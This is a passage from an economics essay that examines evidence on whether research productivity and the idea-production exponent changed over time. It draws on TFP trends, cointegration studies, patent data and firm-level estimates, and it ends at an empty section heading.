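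A Bai-Perron test on the yearly increments in US TFP from 1890 to 2019 found a single break. The best estimate is 1933, but any date from the late 1920s to the Second World War is plausible. The increment more than tripled, from 0.017 to 0.057, with TFP in 1890 set to 1. Philippon attributes the change to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Using British income per person as a stand-in for TFP, he found earlier breaks in the second half of the seventeenth century and around 1830. He therefore proposes a hybrid model in which growth is linear for generations, with a 0.5% to 1% chance each year that a new general-purpose technology changes the increment.

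Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea more formally in *Is Growth Additive?* (The first author is Callum Jones, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) They let the trend drift in both models, so the exponential one could adapt to slowdowns, and scored each on its ten-year forecasts. They started with a 10% weight on the additive model. The weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, because the jump in the 1930s looks much like exponential growth, and then rose to nearly 100%. It did so even when they allowed the exponential model two breaks and the additive model one. Forecasts by professional economists also fitted the additive model better.

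What this implies for beta depends on research effort. In the law of motion, the yearly addition to TFP grows at φ times the growth rate of TFP plus λ times the growth rate of effort. For the addition to stay constant, the two terms have to cancel:

β = 1 + λ × (growth rate of effort) / (growth rate of TFP)

If research effort is constant, beta is one. Jones and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they suggest that phi is close to zero. But effort has multiplied, so beta can be one only if lambda is zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing. Erdil and colleagues could not quite rule out a lambda of zero, but few growth economists believe it.

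If lambda is one and effort grows steadily by 4.3% a year, constant increments in TFP would require the exponent beta to rise steadily from 2.8 in 1947 to 5.3 in 2007. If effort growth slows in proportion to TFP growth, beta doesn't change. Effort growth did slow, from about 5.2% a year before the mid-1980s to 2.4% after, while TFP growth on Philippon's postwar line fell from 2.45% in 1947 to 1% in 2007. These rates give a beta of 3.1 at the start and 3.4 at the end, so a nearly straight line for TFP is compatible with almost the same beta at both dates.

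The forecasting comparisons do not settle which of these is right, because they include no model with a fixed beta of 3 and measured research effort. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can reject strongly exponential growth but not every model with a weaker curve. They also concede that additive growth does not explain falling research productivity, since it describes the path of TFP and not how researchers produce ideas. The abstract of a later version describes US growth as "conditionally additive".

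Philippon offers a way to reconcile constant increments in TFP with growing research effort. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to a stock of knowledge, and TFP is the logarithm of that stock, then exponential growth in the number of researchers produces linear growth in TFP. In this model, beta is one for knowledge, but it keeps rising for TFP because of the logarithm.

He also argues from the history of electricity. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, TFP today would be 58% higher under exponential growth, which he finds implausible, and about 10% higher under additive growth. This is a good argument against a beta of zero but not against a beta of 3, because any beta above zero makes the percentage effect of a head start fade.

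How straight the line is also depends on whether economists count the gains from a better-educated workforce. Philippon's preferred series includes them. Fernald's main series removes them, and its fitted yearly increment shrinks by about 40% between 1947 and 2019. That trend is not statistically significant (its t-statistic is −1.1), which reflects the noise in the data as much as the shape of growth. Outside the United States, Philippon's own figures show that increments fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan after 1990.

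### What TFP measures besides ideas

TFP growth is the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain, so it picks up anything else that affects output. The official definition on FRED includes technological change, efficiency, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources.

Changes in capacity use cause the largest year-to-year swings in measured TFP. If a factory cuts one of its two shifts, its output falls but its machines still count in full as capital, so measured TFP falls even though no knowledge has been lost. In 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries. Output fell in 64 of them, and it is unlikely that so many industries lost knowledge. Fernald's adjusted series tries to remove the effect of capacity use. This matters for dating breaks in the trend, since a deep recession can be mistaken for a lasting slowdown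 in TFP growth. Averaging over a decade removes much of the effect, but not all of it if the decade has unusually many years of low capacity use.

Reallocation is a more serious problem for estimates of beta because it can last for decades. When workers move from a less productive firm to a more productive one, TFP rises without any new idea. Murray attributes the slowdown after 2004 to industries that make or rely heavily on information technology. The causes may have included slower technical progress and slower movement of resources to the best firms in high-tech industries. Movement of labour between industries explained only 1.9% of the slowdown in labour productivity. Murray also concluded that errors in measuring output explained at most a small fraction of the slowdown.

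Discrimination had a similar effect on a larger scale. In 1960, many talented women and black men were not working in the occupations that suited them best. According to research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, which Philippon cites, the improvement since then explains 20% to 40% of growth in labour productivity. If the same share applied to TFP, ideas would account for only 60% to 80% of the growth used to calculate beta, and beta would rise from 3.1 to between 3.9 and 5.2.

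Such a gain can also make the exponent appear to change. Suppose ideas add 1% a year to TFP throughout, and better use of talent adds another 0.5% until everyone is in the right job. TFP growth and measured research productivity then both fall by a third. A break test would detect a break at that point, even though researchers are as productive as before.

Automation also complicates the measure. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at individual tasks. Much of the gain from automation therefore comes from giving more tasks to machines that keep improving. How fast this happens depends partly on when firms adopt the machines, which may be long after researchers invented them, as with electricity in the 1930s. Dividing a decade's TFP growth by the same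 decade's research effort ignores this delay.

Some economists count patents instead of using TFP, which avoids these problems but introduces others. Measured research effort also excludes foreign research, which is a growing problem if American firms increasingly use ideas from abroad. In that case, the number of researchers behind US growth has risen more than 23-fold, and research productivity has fallen more than 41-fold.

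## Research effort and productivity across rich countries

A single country's history contains too little information to show whether the exponent was constant, but many rich countries have decades of data on both TFP and research. Economists usually test these data for cointegration, which is a fixed long-run relation between series that drift over time. Most of them wanted to know whether beta is zero, but the tests also provide evidence on whether beta was constant, because constant exponents imply a fixed relation between the logs of TFP and research effort.

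### A fixed relation between two trends

Wheat prices in two neighbouring cities are an example of cointegration. Either price can drift anywhere over the decades, but the gap between them keeps returning to about the same size because traders buy in the cheaper city and sell in the more expensive one.

The law of motion contains a similar correction. With r equal to lambda divided by beta, it can take the form

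growth rate of A = θ × (A / S^r)^(−β)

If TFP growth fluctuates around a constant average, the ratio in brackets must too, so the gap between log A and r × log S must keep returning to the same value. When technology gets ahead of research effort, growth slows until effort catches up, and when technology falls behind, growth speeds up.

In the simplest test, a researcher regresses log A on log S and checks whether the residuals keep returning to zero. The researcher starts by assuming that the residuals have a unit root, which means that disturbances never fade, and concludes that the series are cointegrated only if the test rejects this assumption.

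Failure to find cointegration has several possible explanations. If beta is zero, nothing pulls technology back towards research effort. A lasting change in theta or in r also disrupts the relation, and a short sample may be too small to detect a relation that exists. Finding cointegration does not prove that beta was constant, because beta and lambda could have doubled together and left r unchanged.

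### Effort spread over more products

The main rivals to semi-endogenous models are Schumpeterian models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In these models, phi is exactly one and beta is zero, but firms spread research over a growing number of products, Q:

growth rate of A = θ × (S / Q)^λ

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, explain that a larger population has more people who can enter an industry with a new product, so the number of products, Q, grows in proportion to population in the long run. Growth then depends on the share of resources a society devotes to research. A constant share can sustain constant growth forever, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it can do so only while the population keeps growing.

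Research productivity for the whole economy still falls in a Schumpeterian model. If lambda is one and the number of products grows by 1.5% a year, it falls by 1.5% a year, even though the researchers working on any one product are as productive as before. With TFP growth of 1.5%, an economist who ignored the number of products would calculate a beta of 1 when the true value is zero. The calculated beta would also change whenever product growth and TFP growth diverged. In hybrid models, beta is above zero and the number of products grows more slowly than the population.

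### The main tests

The debate began when Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found that a permanent increase in investment raised growth in advanced economies for only eight to ten years. This contradicted models in which the increase raises growth permanently. He also observed that US growth had not risen as research effort increased, which ruled out the earliest research-based growth models but neither of their successors.

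Ha and Howitt compared the semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models using US data from 1950 to 2000. TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year with no significant trend, while the growth rate of the number of researchers in the five largest rich economies fell by more than two-thirds. In a semi-endogenous model, that fall should eventually have slowed TFP growth. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957, as a Schumpeterian model requires for steady growth.

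Their formal tests supported the same conclusion. They found no cointegration between TFP and any of three measures of research effort, even at the 10% level. All seven of their measures of research relative to the size of the economy appeared to return to a stable level. They also fitted the semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models to data ending between 1980 and 1995, then forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model kept predicting a slowdown while growth was rising, and its average error was almost twice the Schumpeterian model's.

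But those forecasts stopped during the acceleration of the 1990s. TFP growth did fall sharply after 2004, though later than the model had predicted. Ha and Howitt wrote that their cointegration tests were not a decisive refutation, because failing to detect a relation doesn't prove that none exists.

The results also depend on what counts as research. Space and defence accounted for more than half of US research spending in some years. When they are excluded, the growth rate of researcher numbers has no significant downward trend, and research spending rises steadily as a share of GDP. These trends fit the semi-endogenous model better. The cointegration tests still favoured the Schumpeterian model when Ha and Howitt measured civilian research by spending, but civilian researchers as a share of employment no longer returned to a stable level.

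Several later studies supported Ha and Howitt. *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Madsen, 2008) used data from rich countries, some of it going back to 1870. *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain the Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production* (Ang and Madsen, 2009) studied six fast-growing Asian economies. *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications* (Saunoris and Payne, 2011) again studied the United States.

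Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, counted 17 studies that tested the theories against each other. Nine supported Schumpeterian models, three supported the hybrid and only one supported a purely semi-endogenous model. Three contradicted all the models, and one was evidence against semi-endogenous growth but not for the alternative.

Herzer argues that much of this evidence is unreliable because researchers filled large gaps in many of the series by interpolation. Ang and Madsen, for example, had no research data for China from 1961 to 1977, or for Singapore or Taiwan before 1970. Errors in the interpolated values can hide a real relation between research and TFP.

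Another problem is that the result of a unit-root test can depend on how many past years, or lags, it includes. The share of American workers employed as researchers roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. When Herzer ran a standard test with one lag, the share appeared to return to a stable level. With four lags it did not, which is more believable for a series that tripled.

For his own tests, Herzer used counts of researchers with no interpolated years. They covered the United States and 19 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Researchers' share of employment rose in every country from 1981 to 2014, but TFP growth did not rise persistently in any of them. TFP was cointegrated with the number of researchers, but the number of researchers was not cointegrated with employment. Both results favour semi-endogenous growth theory. However, when he measured research by spending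 adjusted for general inflation, the results supported neither theory.

Kruse-Andersen also found evidence against a beta of zero, using a model that links productivity to employment and the share of resources going to research. In his 2017 working paper, *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, he forecast that growth in US GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1% a year. In the 2023 journal version, he extended the data to 2018 and found that innovations become harder to achieve as technology advances.

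| Study | Countries and years | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | United States, 1950–2000 | Schumpeterian |
| Madsen | 21 OECD countries, 1965–2004, and 14 OECD countries, 1900–2004 | Schumpeterian |
| Ang and Madsen | Six Asian economies, 1953–2006 | Schumpeterian |
| Saunoris and Payne | United States, 1960–2007 | Schumpeterian |
| Kruse-Andersen | United States, 1953–2014 and 1953–2018 | Semi-endogenous or another model with beta above zero |
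| Herzer | United States and 19 other OECD countries, 1981–2014 | Semi-endogenous |

In the table, Kruse-Andersen and Herzer, who favour a positive beta, used data that include the slow growth after 2004, while the data in the other studies end before that slowdown or soon after it began. The dates do not fully explain the disagreement, because the methods also differ and four of the studies in Herzer's review favoured a positive beta with data that end by 2003. Results that vary this much with the sample and the method are a weak basis for choosing between theories. Evidence from individual products is more direct and gives a better reason to think that beta is above zero. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell within products, whereas a Schumpeterian model predicts that it should stay constant.

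### Whether the relation changed

Few of these studies examined whether the relation between TFP and research stayed the same over time. Ha and Howitt repeated their cointegration tests with data starting in 1965, 1970 and 1975. The results barely changed, but Ha and Howitt had found no relation in the full sample, so this is not evidence of a stable relation.

Herzer tested for stability in the United States with a method by Bruce Hansen, whose null hypothesis is that the coefficients are constant. The p-values were 0.69 and 0.39 for two ways of estimating the relation, far too high to reject constancy. But with only 31 to 33 annual observations, the test could easily have missed a large change. It also covered r and the level of the relation, and did not test beta separately.

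The estimate of r was 0.37 for the United States and 0.17 for the other 19 countries. If lambda is one, these correspond to betas of 2.7 and 6.0. The American beta is close to Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. The lower r elsewhere could come from Herzer's method rather than from ideas being harder to find there. Herzer subtracted the average across countries from each year's data, which removes progress that all of them share. If ideas cross borders easily, a country's own researchers will then appear to contribute little to its productivity.

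Comparing Ha and Howitt's study with Herzer's gives a hint that r rose in the United States. Ha and Howitt's estimate for American researchers from 1950 to 2000 is also 0.37, but they measured productivity in labour-augmenting terms, as if all progress made workers more effective. With a capital share of one third, that measure grows 1.5 times as fast as Herzer's, so their r is about 0.25 on Herzer's scale. If the estimates are taken literally, r was about 50% higher in Herzer's later sample, and beta (with lambda at one) fell from 4.0 to 2.7. This would fit the slower decline in US research productivity after the 1980s. But the two studies counted researchers differently, and Ha and Howitt's estimate means little if the series were not cointegrated.

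Herzer also reports separate exponents, which look very different from those of Bloom and colleagues. For the United States, phi is 0.66 and lambda is 0.13, so beta would be 0.34. For the other countries, phi is 0.93 and lambda is 0.01. These figures are doubtful because Herzer equates beta with the speed at which TFP returns to its long-run relation with research, which in the United States is 34% of the gap each year. That speed is roughly beta multiplied by the growth rate of TFP in the law of motion. With growth of about 1% a year, a speed of 34% would require a beta above 30.

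The discrepancy arises because Herzer's regression uses the growth rate of TFP, whereas the law of motion, in logarithms, uses the logarithm of that rate. His lambda is r multiplied by the same speed, so it is no better as a measure of crowding. The 34% probably reflects TFP's recoveries from recessions, which usually happen within a few years. The estimate of r does not have this problem.

The longest series come from Britain. Jakob Madsen and two co-authors studied data from 1620 to 2006, using patents to measure research. According to Herzer, they found that the number of long-run relations varied with the period and the test, and they concluded from this that semi-endogenous theory was wrong. Changes in the exponents over four centuries could produce the same result. The method could too, because they assumed a single relation in every period when estimating its coefficients, despite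 weak evidence for one.

### The average across studies

Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira (2018) did a meta-analysis of estimates of phi, which measures how existing knowledge affects the production of new knowledge. Herzer reports that their average estimate was close to one but below it. Neves and Sequeira also did a companion analysis, summarised by Erdil and colleagues, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, so lambda is well below one.

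A phi close to one is far from the −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the US economy. A doubling of technology would reduce research productivity by only 7% if phi were 0.9, but by 88% if it were −2.1.

Much of this gap probably comes from measuring knowledge by patents. Each year, researchers typically add new patents to a stock and subtract, say, 15% of the stock for obsolescence. If patenting grows at a steady rate, the stock stays proportional to the number of new patents each year. A regression of the log of new patents on the log of the stock will then tend to give a coefficient near one, whatever the true phi.

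Individual estimates also vary widely. Among the studies Herzer reviewed, a study of 17 OECD countries produced some estimates of phi far below one, while a study of five Asian countries produced only estimates above one. A third study, of 19 OECD countries, found that phi varied by country but was below one in nearly all of them. All three samples fall between 1973 and 2000, so the results differ mainly because of the countries and methods, not the period studied. Surveys of the literature also differ. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson chose a phi of one half in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), as consistent with their own survey.

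An average over such studies is not evidence that the exponent phi was stable over time, because combining early and late samples would hide any decline.

### Germany, China and other countries

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the firm-level part of Bloom and colleagues' study for Germany and China. They compared firms' research with growth in sales, employment, sales per employee and market value. Clancy reports that they found firms in both countries need more and more research to grow by the same percentage. The decline is therefore not unique to American institutions or statistics.

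The exponent may still differ among the three countries, because the decline rate also depends on how fast firms grow. A firm's sales can also rise because it enters a larger market, which has little to do with how hard ideas are to find.

Broader comparisons find the same decline, with exceptions. Clancy cites work by Tsutomu Miyagawa and Takayuki Ishikawa, who found that research productivity mostly fell in industries across several countries from 1996 to 2015. Cantner, Graf and colleagues found a slowdown in innovation across ten OECD countries, with differences between industries, in *The Compositional Nature of Productivity and Innovation Slowdown* (2018). They suggest that researchers may have exhausted existing technological opportunities, and that newer technologies may not yet have had their full effect. A rising beta could produce that exhaustion, while a delay in the effect of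 newer technologies would lower measured research productivity only temporarily.

### Falling ability among researchers

Part of the decline may be temporary for another reason. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2023) argue that as research employs a larger share of the workforce, the average ability of researchers falls because the people best suited to research tend to enter first. Dividing research spending by wages should partly correct for this. But Erdil and colleagues, citing Ekerdt and Wu, note that the correction may be inadequate if the latest recruit is less productive than the average researcher.

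A simple extension of the law of motion shows the consequences. Suppose that average ability falls by κ per cent for each 1% rise in the share of workers in research, and that lambda is one. Then

growth rate of P = −β × (growth rate of A) − κ × (growth rate of the research share)

The final term reflects a fall in average ability, which happens only while researchers' share of the workforce rises, and that share cannot rise forever. Ordinary crowding, in which researchers duplicate each other's work, can continue for as long as their number grows, even if the workforce grows equally fast.

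If the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year, the workforce by 1.5% and TFP by 1.5%, researchers' share of the workforce rises by 3% a year. With κ at one third, falling ability then accounts for 1 percentage point of the 4.5% yearly decline in research productivity. The true beta is 2.3, but an economist who ignored the fall in ability would calculate 3.

If the share then stops rising, the decline rate immediately drops from 4.5% to 3.5%. TFP growth slows over time because the number of researchers grows only as fast as the workforce, and the decline rate gradually falls to 1.5%. The calculated beta falls from 3 to 2.3 even though the true exponent does not change. Long-run TFP growth is about 0.64% a year, compared with 0.5% if the true beta were 3.

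The size of this effect in the United States depends on whether the relevant share is research spending in GDP or researchers in the workforce. Research spending was roughly constant relative to GDP from the late 1950s to 2000, so by that measure falling ability could have had only a small effect. The effect could have been larger if the share of workers employed as researchers is what matters, because that share kept rising. Even on generous assumptions, falling ability explains only a small part of why research productivity declined more slowly after the 1980s. Growth in research effort fell by about 2.8 percentage points. If that whole change came from the research share and κ was one third, falling ability would explain about 0.9 points of the 5.3-point drop in the rate of decline.

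Immigration may have made the effect smaller still. Employers who recruit abroad draw on a larger pool of talent, so average ability may have fallen less than one would expect from the rising share of researchers in the American workforce. Ha and Howitt report that the number of Americans of college age fell by more than 21% between 1980 and 2000, and that undergraduate engineering enrolment fell by 16% between 1983 and 1996. Yet the number of research workers seems to have grown in the late 1990s, which Ha and Howitt attribute to immigration from countries such as China and India.

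## Patents and research spending in the United States

Research productivity, measured as TFP growth divided by research effort, depends on both how many ideas researchers produce and how much those ideas raise output. A decline could come from either, and an exponent fitted to TFP cannot show which. Patent counts help separate the two because they measure ideas before most of them have affected output.

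### The fall in patents per researcher

Patent data long seemed to confirm that research was getting harder. In the 1980s and 1990s, Robert Evenson, Samuel Kortum and Zvi Griliches wrote about a fall in patents per researcher or per dollar of research spending. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), some of the main growth models of the 1990s were attempts to explain this fall.

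In Kortum's 1997 model, researchers keep trying new techniques and patent those that beat the best existing one. As the best technique improves, a smaller share of attempts succeeds, so a growing number of researchers produces a steady number of patents. Each patent raises productivity by the same percentage on average, so growth is steady too. Bloom and colleagues also count a given percentage gain in productivity as one idea, and they note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit this definition.

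Firms' patenting also seemed to become less responsive to research spending. Jerry Hausman, Bronwyn Hall and Griliches studied 128 American firms from 1968 to 1974. Their estimates imply that 10% more research spending was associated with about 4.7% more patents at the start of the period and 3.3% more at the end.

### What one patent stands for

Economists can infer beta from the number of patents per researcher only if they know how much progress a patent represents. If each patent is a constant percentage improvement, as in Kortum's model, patents per researcher equals research productivity, and a flat series means beta is zero. But if each patent adds the same absolute amount to a stock of knowledge, a flat series means phi is zero and beta is one (with lambda at one).

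*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) provides the figures to compare these interpretations for the United States from 1968 to 2019.

| | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Patent applications | 3.2% |
| Patents in force | 2.4% |
| Research labour | 2.1% |
| Research capital | 3.4% |
| Applications per researcher | 1.1% |
| Applications as a share of patents in force, per researcher | −1.3% |

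If each patent is a percentage improvement, research productivity rose by 1.1% a year and beta was below zero. If each patent is instead an equal addition to a stock, research productivity fell by 1.3% a year, or by 1.6% when Growiec and colleagues measured research effort as spending divided by wages. Dividing these two rates of decline by the 2.4% annual growth of patents in force gives a beta of about 0.5 to 0.7.

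This beta is on a different scale from the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated from TFP. TFP grew roughly half as fast as patents in force, so the patent figures correspond to a beta of perhaps 1.1 to 1.4 on the TFP scale, which is less than half of 3.1 but well above zero. Patents in force are an imperfect measure of knowledge, because an idea remains known after its patent expires.

### Patents per dollar since 1977

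Fort and colleagues matched American patents to 1977–2021 Census records of private firms with employees. They counted granted patents by application year and stopped at 2016 because the patent office can take years to decide on an application.

Patents per dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among the publicly traded firms in Compustat, a commercial database that many earlier researchers used, the ratio ended lower than it started. These firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell more, from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, so a study of large listed manufacturers would miss much of the growth in patenting.

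Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of dividing it by wages. Skilled wages rose faster than prices, so this choice exaggerates the growth of research effort and probably worked against their conclusion. The sample is a bigger concern, because the ratio covers only firms in the government's research surveys. Until 1992 those surveys included only manufacturers known to do research, so part of the increase could come from adding other kinds of firm.

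### The elasticity within firms

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it does more research:

patents = firm effect × period effect × (research stock)^η

The research stock is the firm's past research spending, with 15% written off each year. The elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in patents that goes with a 1% rise in the firm's research stock. It is estimated from changes within the same firm, because the firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, such as one always patenting more than another with the same budget.

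Fort and colleagues report in their main text that the elasticity for research spending rose from 0.26 in 1977–1981 to 0.48 in 2012–2016. Their appendix gives a slightly larger increase. They repeated the analysis with payrolls, which are available for many firms outside the research surveys.

| Measure of research | η, 1977–1981 | η, 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.265 | 0.506 |
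| Payroll in professional services and management | 0.260 | 0.386 |
| Payroll in research laboratories | 0.088 | 0.198 |
| Total payroll | 0.465 | 0.624 |

The increase in the elasticity for research spending is about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show that spending causes patents, because a firm that makes a promising discovery may both spend more and patent more. Fort and colleagues reply that this effect would have to become stronger over time to explain a rising elasticity.

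Neither phi nor beta appears in this elasticity. Both exponents describe how the stock of existing knowledge affects new research. Fort and colleagues assume that all firms draw on the same stock, so its effect is the same for every firm in a given period and is included in the period effect. The elasticity could therefore double whether beta rose, fell or stayed the same. It could also double while every firm got fewer patents per dollar, because it compares percentage changes, not levels. The closest parameter to η is lambda, but lambda applies to all researchers together and includes duplication between rival firms.

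The period effects also provide information about beta. Fort and colleagues estimated them for three measures of ideas (patents, citations and unusually original patents) and several measures of research, in both the Census and Compustat data. The effects showed a statistically significant long-run decline in only 2 of 18 specifications. Both used ordinary patent counts, with research measured by spending in one and by total payroll in the other.

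Fort and colleagues take this as evidence that ideas are not getting harder to find. But their equation makes the period effect proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the stock of patents. As the stock grew, the period effects would have risen at the same rate if β were zero and stayed flat if β were one. Flat effects are therefore evidence against severe fishing out, but they also contradict models in which a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth.

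The period effects are also hard to interpret when the elasticity changes. Each one gives the height of the line at a research stock of one unit, far below that of a typical research firm. If the slope rises while typical firms patent as much as before, the line's height at one unit falls. This could explain some or all of the decline in the two exceptions. Even if the elasticity is constant, beta can be identified from the period effects only if patent law and everything else that affects all firms stayed the same.

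### A separate beta for every period

Fort and colleagues also object to the way economists calculate beta. The law of motion has one exponent, but choosing a new value for each period and sector would let it match any data perfectly. They suggest three alternatives to a changing beta. Researchers may have become more or less productive for other reasons, such as policy. The effect of ideas on output may have changed. Or something unrelated to ideas, such as regulation or weaker competition, may have slowed growth.

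A single fall in theta could also explain the betas for the three eras of US TFP (2.5, 5.6 and 2.2), which is a good reason not to treat them as three separate facts about research. This objection is less persuasive for sectors, whose betas are not on a common scale and would probably differ anyway. Bloom and colleagues also calculated one beta for each series, rather than one for each period.

### From patents to growth

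Even if firms still find ideas as easily as before, those ideas might have become less useful. Fort and colleagues tested this by comparing the growth of each firm's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. In 1977–1982, an extra 10 percentage points of patent growth went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker. In later periods the figure ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 points without a clear trend, and was 3.7 in 2012–2017.

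Fort and colleagues found that the growth firms had in common, after adjusting for their patents, size and age, fell from the early 1990s onwards. In a related calculation for total sales, patents accounted for 19 of the 70 percentage points of growth among patenting firms between 1977 and 2017.

These results are weaker evidence about the whole economy than about individual firms. A firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to total output. And when one firm's idea helps others, the benefit to the others appears in the part of growth common to firms, not in the link between a firm's own patents and its sales. Fort and colleagues suggest that such spillovers may have weakened. If they did, research would contribute less to TFP even though it remained as productive as ever for the firms doing it.

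More patents don't imply faster growth either. Fort and colleagues point out that their elasticities predict more patents per year when firms spend more, but not a faster percentage increase in the stock of patents. For example, a stock of 1,000 patents grows by 10% when firms add 100, but a stock of 2,000 grows by only 7.5% when they add 150.

### Researchers and their equipment

Growiec and colleagues offer a lack of equipment as another explanation for the apparent decline in research productivity. They treat research capital, such as computers and laboratories, as an input alongside researchers, and let the productivity of each change over time.

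The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and capital is 0.7 to 0.8. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to capital, laboratories use about 7% to 8% more capital per researcher. An elasticity below one means the two inputs are complements, so having more of one does not make up well for a shortage of the other.

In Growiec and colleagues' preferred estimates with patent applications as the output, the productivity of research labour rises by 1.1% a year and the productivity of research capital moves in a long wave. The combined productivity of the two inputs falls until the 1980s, rises until about 2010 and then starts falling again. Because this combined measure fluctuates around a constant mean, they conclude that the real problem is a scarcity of research capital.

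The growth rates in their data make this explanation less convincing. Research capital grew faster than research labour (3.4% a year against 2.1%), so including it raises the growth of total effort. With a weight of one third on capital, the two inputs together grew by about 2.5% a year. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, but as a share of patents in force they grew by only 0.8%. Research productivity in percentage terms therefore fell by about 1.7% a year, slightly faster than when researchers are the only input. They find no long-run decline mainly because they count patents in absolute numbers, not because they include capital.

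Capital is scarce in Growiec and colleagues' model only because its estimated productivity fell by an average of 1.3% to 1.6% a year. One could equally say that ideas became harder to find with a given amount of equipment. Their measure of capital is also questionable, because they built it from government figures for research and development investment, which include researchers' salaries. This makes it closer to a stock of past research than to a stock of equipment.

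When they used TFP growth as the output, they found that the productivity of research labour fell by 2.5% a year and that of research capital by about 3.5%. These results differ from those for patents partly because TFP also reflects things other than ideas. They acknowledge that it also matters that TFP growth is a percentage, while a count of patents is an absolute number.

If research capital and researchers are complements, beta could appear to rise even if it were constant. Suppose research capital grows by 5% a year and the number of researchers by 2%, and each initially has a weight of one half. Effective research effort then grows by 3.5% at first, but its growth falls towards 2% as researchers become the bottleneck. An economist who kept assuming 3.5% would overstate the yearly fall in research productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points. With TFP growth of 1.5%, the calculated beta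 would be too high by up to one.

Lorenz Ekerdt found evidence for this kind of slowdown in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024). He estimates that inputs other than labour account for at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s, and his results also favour complementarity. This suggests that researchers were the slow-growing input, whereas Growiec and colleagues conclude that it was capital.

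Growiec and colleagues also looked for breaks in the growth of patent applications. They fitted a simple model in which each year's growth depends on the previous year's, updated it with each new year of data, and checked when its errors became unusually large. They report a break in the early 1980s in the main text, but describe instability around the mid-1980s, the mid-1990s and the 2008–2009 recession in the appendix. They call the exercise exploratory, and it can't show that an exponent changed because it tracks the number of patents, not patents per researcher.

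### Listed firms and manufacturing

Research productivity looks much worse when economists measure it by firms' growth. Bloom and colleagues used Compustat data from 1980 to 2015 to compare each firm's average growth in a decade with its effective number of researchers. The table shows the yearly fall in research productivity for firms they could follow over two, three or four decades.

| Measure of growth | Two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
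|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Stock-market value | 12.2% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| Employment | 10.3% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Sales per worker | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The average decline is about 9% a year, which would reduce research productivity more than twentyfold in 35 years. Fort and colleagues found no comparable decline in patents per dollar of research spending, even among Compustat firms. The result therefore depends much more on whether progress is measured by patents or by growth than on which firms are studied.

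Part of the fall in the Compustat figures is probably due to firms getting older. Suppose a young company's sales grow by 20% a year when it joins the stock market and by 5% a year twenty years later, while its research effort grows by 7% a year. Its research productivity would fall by about 14% a year, and half of that fall would come from the slowdown in sales growth. Such a slowdown is normal for a successful firm, and it is weak evidence about the whole economy, where new firms keep replacing old ones.

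Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's growth was negative, because innovation does not make firms shrink. The decline in research productivity does not depend on this rule. When they instead set very low or negative growth rates to a small positive number, the three-decade decline by the sales measure was 10.3% rather than 11.1%. Firms varied widely. By the same measure, research productivity rose at 22% of the firms observed for two decades.

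The columns can't show whether the decline was steady, because they cover different firms. The four-decade column for sales has only 149 firms, all of which survived and kept reporting research spending, while the two-decade column has 1,712.

Lashkari and Pearce, in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (2026), report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by about 1.3% a year from 1987 to 2007 but hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Research spending relative to output rose over the same decades. Productivity growth slowed at both large and small firms, and in both fast-growing and slow-growing industries.

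Lashkari and Pearce estimated how much an industry's research raises its productivity in the next four-year period, given its current productivity. The effect was a third to a half smaller for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the drop after 2006 was probably even larger. Lashkari and Pearce had too few years of data after 2006 to estimate the effect for that period separately.

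The results for individual firms were less consistent. In one specification for labour productivity, the effect fell from 0.103 to 0.066. The difference narrowed when Lashkari and Pearce allowed for changes that affected all firms at the same time. They consider the industry results more reliable because research by one firm also affects others.

A weaker effect of research on productivity isn't evidence that beta rose. In the law of motion, 1% more research effort raises growth by lambda per cent of its current rate. With lambda at one and TFP growth of 1.3% a year, that makes productivity about 0.05% higher after four years. If growth falls almost to zero, this effect does too, even if neither exponent has changed. Lashkari and Pearce acknowledge that their estimates can't distinguish a lasting change in how research works from a shift towards harder problems. They also mention a 2025 study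 by Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang, which found that ideas were not getting harder to find.

### Whether patents still measure the same thing

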